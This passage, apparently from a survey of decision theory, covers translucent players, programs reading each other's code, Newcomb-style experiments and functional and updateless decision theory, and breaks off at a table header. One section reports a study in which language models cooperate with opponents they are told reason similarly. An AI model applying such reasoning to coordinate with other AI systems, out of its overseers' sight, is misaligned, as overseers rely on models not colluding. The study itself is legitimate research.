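Gauthier and Frank mainly ask whether people can detect a standing disposition. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, consider players who may detect a particular decision. In their example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing always brings a small gain g, and being sued costs a larger amount L. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and someone might leak it.

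Suppose that a firm expects its rival not to sue, but thinks there is a probability ε that a decision to sue would leak and that the rival would then sue as well. Deciding to sue is worth g − εL, so the firm does better not to sue if

εL > g

If suing brings $1 million and being sued costs $20 million, a leak probability above 5 per cent is enough to deter a suit. The rival's reaction is reasonable, because suing always brings in money and only the fear of retaliation was holding the rival back. Halpern and Pass suggest that the same reasoning can apply to individuals who believe their guilt would show, and that two countries might benefit from spying on each other.

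In standard game theory, a player compares strategies while keeping her beliefs about the other players the same. Halpern and Pass let those beliefs depend on the strategy she is considering. If she intends to play s, this is rational when, for every alternative s′,

u(s, μ) ≥ u(s′, μ′)

Here μ is what she expects others to do if she keeps to s, and μ′ is what she thinks they would do if she switched to s′. The standard theory assumes that μ′ = μ.

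Halpern and Pass then ask what players could do if they were all rational in this sense, all believed that the others would still be rational if they themselves switched strategies, and so on. Such players would rule out every strategy whose best possible payoff was lower than the worst possible payoff of an alternative, then repeat the test on the strategies that remained. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can yield 2/3 and defecting can yield as little as 1/3, so neither is ruled out.

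This result does not depend on why a player thinks others would respond. She might believe that her decision could leak, or that her partner reasons exactly as she does. Halpern and Pass therefore regard Spohn's dependency equilibria as perhaps the closest earlier idea. But a follower of CDT can take only the belief about leaks into account.

### Explaining cooperation in experiments

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use this idea to explain why many people cooperate with strangers in games played only once. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. A player who intends to cooperate thinks that her partner will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switches to defecting, the partner will detect this with probability α and defect too. Then:

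U(cooperate) = βb − c

U(defect) = (1 − α)βb

Subtracting one from the other shows that cooperation is at least as good when

αβb ≥ c

The probabilities multiply because detection matters only if the partner was going to cooperate. If b is ten times c and the player expects half of people to cooperate, a detection probability of 0.2 is enough. If she expects only one in five to cooperate, the detection probability has to be 0.5. With Newcomb's prizes, the threshold for αβ is only 0.001, the same as for Δ in Sjölander's model.

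Capraro and Halpern apply the same assumptions to three other games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical damaged luggage. If their claims differ, both receive the lower amount, but the lower claimant gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size. In the Public Goods game, players contribute to a pool that is multiplied and divided equally. In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and the cheapest makes all the sales. The model recovers these patterns from earlier experiments:

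| Game | What cooperating means | How cooperation varies |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Paying c to give the partner b | Rises with the benefit, falls with the cost |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Making the highest allowed claim | Falls as the bonus and penalty grow |
| Public Goods game | Contributing everything | Rises with the return on contributions and the number of players |
| Bertrand competition | Charging the highest allowed price | Falls with the number of firms and the lowest allowed price |

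The opposite effects of group size are the most interesting test. In the Public Goods game, let ρ be what each player receives for every dollar that anyone contributes. Someone who keeps a dollar gains 1 − ρ, but every player who detects this and would otherwise have contributed now withholds a dollar, which costs her ρ. With N players, contributing is at least as good when

αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ

If α = 0.2 and β = ρ = 0.5, this requires at least 11 players. A larger group helps because more people might notice a defection. In Bertrand competition, though, one firm that charges less ruins the arrangement for everyone who cooperates. The probability that all the other firms cooperate is β^(N − 1), which falls as the group grows.

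To turn these conditions into predictions about populations, Capraro and Halpern assume that people vary widely in α and β, so that changing the payoffs moves some people across the threshold. Most of the rival theories they consider fail to predict at least one of the patterns. For example, one theory in which players choose better options more often, but not always, implies that no more than half of people will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In an experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost, nearly 80 per cent did. But a theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also predicts every pattern, so the patterns are weak evidence that people cooperate because they feel translucent. Capraro and Halpern say that experimenters still need to find out whether people believe they are translucent, and to estimate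 α.

Many of these experiments match anonymous people through computers, where a partner cannot detect anything. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are "arguably inappropriate". They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of watching eyes make people give more in Public Goods games. If they are right, translucency can explain why people cooperate in the laboratory, even though the true value of α there is zero and each cooperator loses c.

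The model also starts with a player who already intends to cooperate. A player who intends to defect has no reason to switch, because the model includes no assumption that partners would reward a switch they detected. Capraro and Halpern defend this starting point with experiments in which people cooperated more under time pressure, which suggests that cooperation is often a default. Translucency can explain why people stick with the default, but the default needs another explanation, such as habits that succeed in everyday life.

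### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can be far more transparent than people. J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 studied players who submit programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's code as input and then cooperates or defects. Suppose both players submit this program:

If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

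Both programs cooperate, and each player receives 2/3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched receives at most 1/3. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. According to Halpern and Pass, Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player receives at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves. Mutual defection is one such outcome, so players who can read each other's code can cooperate but won't necessarily do so.

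Checking for identical code is fragile, since an extra space or a different variable name would make two otherwise identical programs defect. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, both may run forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a related example in which one player's rule is to match the other's move and the other's rule is to do the opposite, so no pair of moves satisfies both rules.

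The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that avoid some of these problems. One, which approximates constrained maximisation, cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. Another, which he calls reciprocal cooperation, cooperates only if its opponent would otherwise defect. It does as well as the constrained maximiser against copies of itself and unconditional defectors, and better against unconditional cooperators, because it exploits them. This supports an objection, which Mintoff mentions, that Gauthier shows at most that constrained maximisation is better than one alternative.

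Wärneryd proves that no game can let players observe each other's complete strategies and also allow every possible strategy. With only two strategies, there would be four ways to respond to them with cooperation or defection. Those four responses would themselves be strategies, with sixteen possible ways to respond, and so on without end. Tennenholtz avoids this by allowing only strategies that can be written as programs. Wärneryd instead lets players observe only which broad class an opponent's strategy belongs to. Knowing whether the opponent would cooperate with a cooperator is enough for cooperation, so players do not need to recognise exact copies of themselves.

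### Changing one's mind after being read

When programs play, the code the opponent reads is also the code that runs. Under CDT, a player should submit a conditional cooperator if the opponent is likely to do the same, because the opponent's program responds to the submitted code. Neither player makes another decision once the programs are running.

People can change their minds after someone has read them. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks why a player should expect another to carry out an observed intention if the other would benefit from ignoring it. Suppose a constrained maximiser's partner has recognised her and irrevocably chosen to cooperate. The maximiser would receive 1 by defecting and only 2/3 by cooperating. Like a one-boxer in the second room, she no longer has a causal reason to act on her disposition.

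Translucent players have a reason to keep cooperating only while others can still detect and respond to a change. In the example of the two firms, suing is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below 5 per cent. A decision made in the morning might have a 10 per cent chance of leaking, which would deter both firms. But if a decision made minutes before the deadline would have only a 1 per cent chance of leaking, suing then has an expected gain of $800,000. A rival that foresees this will prepare to sue as well. Cooperation therefore requires the risk of detection to stay high enough until the last moment either firm can act.

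As long as that risk remains, the causal graph is:

Decision → Detection → Other player's act

Because one player's decision can affect the other's act, the game is no longer a strict Newcomb problem, and defection no longer dominates. A two-boxer such as Lewis could consistently cooperate with a partner who might detect a defection and respond to it. But if the partner reads only the player's disposition and then commits to an act, that disposition is again a common cause of both acts, and CDT recommends defecting however accurate the reading is.

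## What people and language models do when told they are predicted

Players who can detect each other's decisions have a causal reason to cooperate. In experiments, many people cooperate or take one box even when they can't detect each other's decisions and no real forecast exists. Researchers have given similar problems to language models, and some models also cooperate. The experiments measure how common this behaviour is and give clues about the reasoning behind it.

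### Cooperating when the other player's move is unknown

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky studied how uncertainty about another player's move affects people's choices. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), they had people play several Prisoner's Dilemmas, each against a different opponent. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* explains that participants sometimes received a "bonus" of learning the opponent's choice before making their own. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists results from seven other experiments with the same three conditions. The table shows how often people cooperated.

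| What the player knew | Shafir and Tversky | Average of seven other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% | 18% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% | 23% |
| Nothing about the opponent's move | 37% | 28% |

Many of Shafir and Tversky's participants defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they did not know it. This conflicts with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that people who would choose the same option whatever they learned should also choose it before learning anything. The effect is weaker in the other experiments, and cooperation was highest under uncertainty in only four of the seven.

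Fairness alone does not explain the 1992 results. People who wanted to return a favour would cooperate most when they knew the other player had cooperated, but participants cooperated more than twice as often when they didn't know the other player's choice.

EDT fits the pattern better. While a player does not know her opponent's move, her own choice may be evidence that the opponent will choose the same way, so EDT may recommend cooperating. Once she knows the move, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and EDT recommends defecting. A player who feels translucent could behave the same way, because an opponent who has already moved can no longer react to anything she reveals.

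Other explanations do not require players to see any link between their choices. Shafir and Tversky argued that people often fail to think through each case, so they may not notice that defecting pays more whatever the opponent does. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* describes a theory that uncertain players attend less to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in the opponent's. *Eristic reasoning* mentions wishful thinking about what the opponent will do. All of these explanations predict extra cooperation under uncertainty, so cooperation rates alone cannot distinguish them.

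### An invented prediction program

After a session of Prisoner's Dilemmas, Shafir and Tversky gave 40 participants a version of Newcomb's problem. According to the instructions, which Neal reproduces, a program from MIT had analysed each person's earlier choices and predicted the next one. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 points or nothing. Supposedly, 92 per cent of earlier participants who took only Box B had found the 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both.

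Of the 40 participants, 65 per cent took one box. EDT would recommend this if they believed the instructions, since one-boxing would have an expected value of 230 points (0.92 × 250) and two-boxing 62.5 points (20 + 0.17 × 250).

Neal gives several reasons why this was not a true Newcomb problem. The claimed accuracy differed between one-boxers (92 per cent) and two-boxers (83 per cent), although he considers this difference minor. The program did not exist, so participants' belief in it had no sound basis. Only about a dollar was at stake, so participants may have cared about things other than money. The low stakes also gave them little reason to question the claim or think for long. The whole session, including dozens of earlier questions, took about 40 minutes. It is also unclear whether participants had good reason to think the program's record applied to them.

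Ahmed raises a different doubt by suggesting that participants may have thought the program detected whatever caused their initial inclination. If so, they could notice that inclination before choosing, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as in the tickle defence. Neal accepts this reasoning but sees little evidence that participants thought about the program this way.

Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people. But the results suggest that something about a person influences both how they play the Prisoner's Dilemma and how many boxes they take. A real Predictor could use such a common cause. With these prizes, even 70 per cent accuracy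 would be enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

### Quasi-magical thinking

Shafir and Tversky used the term "quasi-magical thinking" for some of this behaviour. In ordinary magical thinking, people wrongly believe that an act can influence an outcome, for example that imagining a number can affect the roll of a die. In quasi-magical thinking, people act as if they had such a belief "even though they do not really hold that belief".

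*Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) connects quasi-magical thinking to EDT. A quasi-magical thinker chooses an act because it is evidence of a good outcome, whereas a magical thinker believes that the act causes the outcome. But to call this reasoning quasi-magical is to assume that such evidence should not matter. A defender of EDT could accept the description of what people do but deny that they are acting as if they were mistaken about causes.

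Hammond also considers how common such thinkers must be for cooperation to make sense to them. Suppose that a share ρ of the population are quasi-magical thinkers and everyone else defects. Each quasi-magical thinker expects more people to cooperate if she does, but if she knows ρ, she cannot expect the share of cooperators to exceed it. With the earlier payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and a random partner, her expected payoff is at most 2ρ/3 from cooperating and at least 1/3 from defecting, so she will cooperate only if ρ is above 1/2.

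### People facing an AI predictor

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants in total. In the first two, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI expected them to take that box alone. Others read that a random wheel or generator had determined the contents. The researchers gave no information about the AI's accuracy, and told participants that their choice could not change what was in the box.

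The third study used hypothetical stories. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will attend interviews elsewhere. You then decide whether to accept an interview with another company. Depending on the version, an AI or a human expert made the prediction, or there was no prediction.

| Study | Who or what determined the outcome | Share choosing the one-box option |
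|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | Random wheel | 26% |
| 1 | AI | 41% |
| 2 (601 people) | Random generator | 15.3% |
| 2 | AI, without a conversation | 45% |
| 2 | AI, after a conversation | 42% |
| 3 (303 people) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| 3 | AI | 26.7% |
| 3 | Human expert | 36.6% |

In the second study's conversation, a language model asked participants about their purchases, attitude to luck and feelings of regret, then told them it knew what they would do next. The conversation made no detectable difference, so participants did not need a demonstration of the AI's insight. The effect is also not specific to AI, since human experts had a somewhat larger one.

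Between 15 and 26 per cent of people gave up a dollar even when the contents were random, although everyone had passed a comprehension check. Some one-boxing in the AI conditions may have the same cause, such as carelessness or confusion. The AI raised the rate of one-boxing by 15 percentage points in the first study and by 27 to 30 points in the second.

### How accurate participants thought the AI was

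In the second study, after choosing but before seeing what was in Box B, participants estimated how often the AI would correctly predict the choice they had just made. The average estimate was 62 to 63 per cent for the AI and about 50 per cent for the random generator.

With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the accuracy is above (1 + 1/3)/2, or two-thirds. At the average estimate of 62 per cent, one-boxing is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 and two-boxing is worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

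One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, so those beliefs do not explain their different choices. Naito and Shirado propose that the two groups differed in "internal coherence", meaning how strongly people expect their actions to match what they anticipate doing. In their account, people with high coherence treat their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted, while people with low coherence treat it as independent of the prediction.

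A statistical model that combined causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices better than either alone, though only slightly better than evidential reasoning. The researchers estimated an 83 per cent probability that coherence was higher with the AI than with the random generator, below the usual standard of 95 per cent. The random condition reveals little about coherence, because causal and evidential reasoning both value two-boxing at $1 more than one-boxing when predictions are 50 per cent accurate.

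The accuracy question also omitted something that EDT needs. Participants rated the AI's accuracy only for the choice they had made, but EDT also requires its accuracy for the other choice. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing when

R₁ + R₂ > 4/3

where R₁ and R₂ are the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers. A two-boxer who thought the AI expected everyone to two-box could give a high estimate and still have no evidential reason to take one box.

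Participants' written explanations suggest they had different reasons. One one-boxer assumed the AI was very accurate and committed to Box B. Others tried to outguess the AI by doing the opposite of what they thought it expected. This was a mistake, because anyone who thought the AI had predicted two-boxing would take only Box B, which would be empty if they were right. In the job story, one person declined the other interview to avoid jeopardising an offer the company had already decided on. This is closer to magical thinking than to EDT, because the person treated a settled decision as still open. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common each kind of reasoning was.

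### No prediction, and no advantage to one-boxing

The AI made no real predictions, but believing in a Predictor was enough to make people take one box. In the first study, the researchers programmed the AI to forecast one-boxing for everyone, so one-boxers received $3 and two-boxers received $4.

About 43 per cent of participants in the AI conditions of the first two studies took one box, and each gave up $1 by doing so. Compared with everyone taking both boxes, these choices would have reduced total earnings by 10.7 per cent if the AI had expected everyone to one-box, and by 42.9 per cent if it had expected everyone to two-box.

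In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's forecast after each one. For half of them, the AI always forecast one-boxing, and their one-boxing rate stayed about the same. For the others, it always forecast two-boxing, and their one-boxing rate fell over the five rounds to 30.6 per cent. That final rate was still twice the rate with the random generator in the second study.

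Repeating the game gives players a causal reason to take one box in the early rounds, because they may hope to influence later predictions. That reason should disappear in the last round. Some players still took one box then, which suggests that they had another reason or were following a habit from earlier rounds.

The forecast of two-boxing was correct for 69.4 per cent of that group in the last round, although the AI had learned nothing about them. Across both groups, its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people changed their behaviour. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Here too, overall accuracy reflects the base rate rather than a Predictor's skill.

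### Language models and similar opponents

*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) uses Shafir and Tversky's problems to test how well language models imitate people. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead told nine models to maximise their own points in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs matched those in Spohn's example, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner received nothing.

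The researchers told each model how similarly the other player reasoned about strategic problems, using a score from 0 to 100 per cent. They also told it that both players could see the score and that each was trying to maximise its own points. Each model made ten choices at each score level.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The score affected them in different ways:

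| Model | Response as similarity increased |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its choices, then fell to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed cooperation and defection at every level, with a slow rise in cooperation |

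### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues developed the similarity equilibrium to describe this behaviour. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers switching strategies assumes that others may switch with her. Let λ be the probability that the other player makes the same switch. If both players currently use strategy s, they are in equilibrium when, for every alternative s′,

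u(s, s) ≥ λ × u(s′, s′) + (1 − λ) × u(s′, s)

Each u is the payoff to the player considering the switch, with her own strategy listed first. When λ = 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. When λ = 1, the players always switch together, so they must choose the shared strategy that is best for both.

Suppose that both players cooperate in the experiment's Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who switches to defection receives 1 if the other follows and 3 otherwise. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

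2 ≥ λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 3

which simplifies to λ ≥ 1/2. Switching partly, to cooperating with probability y, would gain (1 − y)(1 − 2λ), so the threshold is the same.

If both players defect, each receives 1. A player who switches to cooperation receives 2 if the other follows and 0 otherwise, which averages 2λ. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium only when λ ≤ 1/2. Mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when λ is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when λ is below 1/2.

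In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. For any cost c and benefit b of this kind, the condition for mutual cooperation is

λb ≥ c

If the partner is certain to cooperate unless she detects a defection, this condition has the same form as Capraro and Halpern's condition for translucent players, with their detection probability α in place of λ. But α describes an effect of the player's decision, while λ may describe only a correlation, so a follower of CDT can use their condition but not always this one.

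### How well the equilibrium describes the models

The condition predicts that larger benefits will produce cooperation at lower similarity. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit from 2 points to 5 and then 10, which lowered the predicted threshold from 50 per cent to 20 and then 10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it had little effect on the models' choices. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini switched sharply from defection to cooperation at 50 per cent similarity, as the equilibrium predicts.

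The other models may have needed higher scores partly because the word "similar" is ambiguous. In one run, Claude assumed that a score of 80 per cent meant the players would choose alike 80 per cent of the time. Cooperating was then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. On this interpretation, cooperation is better only when the score is above 75 per cent.

Some results do not fit the equilibrium. In a three-player Public Goods game, the threshold was also 50 per cent, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time. When the researchers described the same scores as percentages of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent difference and Claude always defected.

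Other results suggest that models sometimes reacted to the word "similarity" regardless of what the score was evidence for. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The researchers also told five models that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score reveals nothing about how the other player reasons or what they will choose, so EDT does not recommend cooperating on the basis of it. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, but when the score reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25 per cent of cases and Gemma in about 67 per cent.

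### The reasons models gave

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons in what the models wrote. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every level of similarity, and concern for the players' total payoff was rare. This is partly because the instructions told models to maximise their own points. As similarity increased, models more often used what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike will reach the same decision and should take this into account.

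Two models could agree that the other player reasoned identically and still make opposite choices. GPT 5.4 mini argued that defection was dominant, so an identical player would also defect. Claude used the same argument at 100 per cent similarity, which may explain why its cooperation fell sharply there. The models that cooperated compared the payoff when both players cooperate with the payoff when both defect. Spohn's account of players who believe each other rational faces the same difficulty.

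These written reasons are useful evidence, especially when changing the payoffs changes the choices in the way the reasons imply. But they may leave out some of what determined a choice, including the effect of wording.

### Why cooperating models did well

The similarity score can be a common cause of both models' choices. If both models see a high score and respond by cooperating, cooperators will usually meet other cooperators, even though neither model's choice affects the other's. Similar training can also make models respond to the score in the same way.

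Kundu and colleagues tested this with scores based on how often pairs of models gave the same answers to other questions. Moral dilemmas produced high scores, and models earned an average of 1.73 points. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, produced much lower scores, and the models then almost always defected and earned 1.02 points.

The high scores therefore led to better results for the models as a group. But any one model that cooperated would have gained another point by defecting, because its opponent saw only the score and could not respond to the choice.

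### Whether the reasoning is correct

A follower of CDT would defect because of the gain from that one defection. Kundu and colleagues accept that a causal theorist who sees similarity as a mere correlation will defect at any score. They offer their equilibrium as a description of what models do, and doubt that their work can settle whether ideal reasoners should do the same.

The money people lost in Naito and Shirado's studies does not refute EDT either, because a defender of EDT could blame the loss on the false belief that an AI had made a real prediction. If an AI had made real predictions and been right more than two-thirds of the time, one-boxers would have earned more on average than two-boxers. Two-boxers would then have given their usual common-cause explanation, so comparing earnings cannot show which rule is correct.

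The number of people or models that follow a rule does not show whether the rule is correct either. Language models learn from human writing, which includes decades of argument about these problems, so their agreement with one side is not independent support for it. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. This would be some evidence for EDT if skill at tasks with known answers also made models better judges of decision theories. But more capable models may have learned different attitudes from their training, and Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer to check those attitudes against.

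## Cases on which the explanations disagree

Philosophers also test decision rules on unusual cases. In the five below, the agent acts too late to influence a forecast or a copy, and sometimes already knows the outcome.

### What timeless and updateless theories recommend

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a successor to timeless decision theory. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and asks which output would have the best results if everything that computes the function produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate Predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that are both adding 6288 and 1048. If both work properly, they must agree, although neither influences the other. If both also happen to be pink, changing the colour of one would not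 change the colour of the other.

FDT recommends one-boxing when the Predictor has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning. It recommends smoking in the smoking lesion case, because a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. Its main drawback, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, is that it requires supposing that a function has a different output from its actual one, which is logically impossible. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition.

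*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) distinguishes two ideas in updateless decision theory. The first is to choose a policy before taking any observations into account, and the second is to treat the choice as fixing the output of an algorithm everywhere it runs. An agent could adopt either idea without the other, and some of the cases below require only one.

### A forecast made before the agent existed

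Meacham describes a Predictor who makes the forecast before the participant is born. In a similar case, the designers of a computer program publish its code in January, the Predictor studies the code and fills the boxes in February, and the program first runs in March.

The program chooses how many boxes to take in March, and its published code is a common cause of the forecast and the choice. On the common-cause account, it should take both boxes. The dispositional account gives the designers a reason to write a one-boxing program in January, but gives the program no reason to one-box in March. On Spohn's reflexive model, the program should also take both boxes, because a decision in March cannot influence a forecast in February. On the simulation argument, it should take one box if the Predictor ran the code in a copy of the room, because it might then be running in February. This assumes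 that the argument applies to programs, which Neal leaves open.

FDT and updateless decision theory recommend one-boxing because the Predictor worked out the output of the same code that the agent runs. It is less clear what FDT recommends if the Predictor bases its predictions only on categories, such as the designers' nationality. Neal argues that either answer is awkward. If FDT recommends two-boxing, its followers will be poorer than one-boxers, so the argument from riches counts against FDT too. If it recommends one-boxing, its followers must imagine that if their output were different, earlier participants would have chosen differently. And if the Predictor simulates people in detail, CDT already recommends one-boxing, so FDT is unnecessary.

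Neal is unsure whether there are intermediate cases, in which the Predictor's model is better than sorting people into categories but is not a conscious simulation. The published program may be such a case, because a Predictor might prove what the code will do without running it. CDT and FDT would then disagree.

### A copy made earlier

Soares and Fallenstein describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program, with Spohn's payoffs of 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. The events happen in this order:

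1. The program has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play, without communicating.

At step 1, a program that follows CDT should turn itself into a cooperator. Both copies will inherit the change, so it can expect 2 points instead of 1. At step 3, it should not make this change, because defecting earns one point more whatever the other copy does. The program has the same goals at both steps, but at step 3 its choice affects only one copy.

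The original code is the common cause of both moves, so the common-cause account recommends defecting at step 4. The dispositional account recommends cooperating only if the program can commit before it is copied. On Spohn's account, a decision made before the copying can influence both moves. After the copying, cooperation is justified only if the copies may regard their decisions as linked, which is the most doubtful part of his view. Translucency does not justify cooperation here, because neither copy can detect what the other is doing.

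Being unsure which copy you are also makes no difference, because you gain a point by defecting whichever you are. If each copy cared about the other's points as much as its own, CDT would recommend cooperating even to a copy that knew which one it was, because cooperating loses it one point and gives the other copy two.

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory recommend cooperation because the same algorithm produces both copies' moves. Choosing a policy in advance would not be enough to produce cooperation, because the copies have made no observations to set aside. A causal reasoner who chose a policy after being copied would still defect.

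Soares and Fallenstein agree that an outsider who could reprogram just one copy after step 2 should make it defect. The dispute is over whether a copy making its own decision is in the same position as that outsider.

### Two transparent boxes

In a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the participant to leave the $1,000 after seeing that both boxes are full. At 99 per cent accuracy, people who would leave the $1,000 average about $990,000, compared with $11,000 for people who would take it.

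If you can see the million in the second box, CDT recommends taking both boxes, and so does EDT, because your choice is no longer evidence about what the second box contains. Followers of either theory would have preferred to commit earlier to taking one box. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, because one-boxing would still be evidence of the million to someone who had not seen it.

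Meacham points out that being unable to bind oneself is a better excuse for EDT than for CDT. A follower of EDT who can bind herself will do so before looking into the boxes and get rich, whereas a follower of CDT with the same ability will still be poor if the Predictor made the forecast before her birth.

On Spohn's account, you should leave the $1,000 if you decided to do so before the forecast, and take it if you are deciding only now. The simulation argument favours one-boxing even though you can see the money. To find out what you would do on seeing a full box, the Predictor has to show your simulation a full box. If you are equally likely to be real or simulated, and the real person would at least take the $1,000 from beside an empty box, leaving the $1,000 gains at least

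½ × 999,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,000

Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent who chooses policies acts as if it can't tell a real observation from part of someone's prediction. A participant who might be a simulation actually can't tell. FDT recommends one-boxing even to an agent without this uncertainty, because the Predictor's forecast depends on the output of the function that the agent is computing.

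### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in the desert who can offer a passing driver only the promise of a later reward. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, cannot enforce payment, and detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Travellers who would pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for those who would not.

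In the desert, the driver predicts from the traveller's face and voice whether the traveller will pay. The traveller makes that choice only after reaching the city, when CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. A traveller who foresees this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave without them.

On the dispositional account, the traveller should become a promise-keeper before meeting the driver, or at least before answering. Spohn's account fits this case better than Newcomb's problem, because the traveller has to decide, while the driver is watching, whether to pay later. That decision helps to cause the rescue, and on Spohn's account the traveller should stick to it. Translucency gives the traveller a reason to remain sincere only while the driver can still respond. If the driver kept the car doors locked until the traveller paid, CDT would recommend paying.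 The simulation argument does not apply, because the driver can notice a blush without a copy of the traveller. FDT and updateless decision theory recommend paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Parfit's hitchhiker is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. They suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the wording, or to the feeling that it is wrong to cheat a rescuer. But the timing can differ, which matters to a causal theorist. The traveller knows the terms before the driver decides, while a participant in Newcomb's problem might first hear about the boxes after they have been filled. On Spohn's account, someone could consistently pay the driver and take both boxes.

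### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable Predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the Predictor gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the Predictor explains all this and asks you for $100. You will never play again.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

if the Predictor is always right. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying just costs you $100, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. The dispositional account recommends committing yourself to pay before you learn the result, as long as this can still affect the prediction. Spohn's account recommends paying only if you had already decided to. Unlike the one-boxers in the other cases, the people who pay here are poorer than the people who refuse. They do better only on an average that includes the tosses that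 landed heads.

The simulation argument can again change what CDT recommends. If the coin landed heads, the Predictor might simulate you being told that it landed tails. If s is the probability that you are this simulation and you want the real person to have the money, you should pay when

s × 10,000 > (1 − s) × 100

or when s is above 1/101, about 1 per cent.

In counterfactual mugging, updateless decision theory recommends paying, because it evaluates the policy before the coin toss. A timeless agent that first takes the result into account would refuse. When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, their contents depend on the agent's algorithm, so the agent can reason that a different output would have meant an empty box. But no output would have changed how the coin landed.

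The table summarises what each account recommends when the agent acts.

| | Forecast before the agent existed | Copy made earlier | Transparent boxes, both full | Hitchhiker, after the rescue | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
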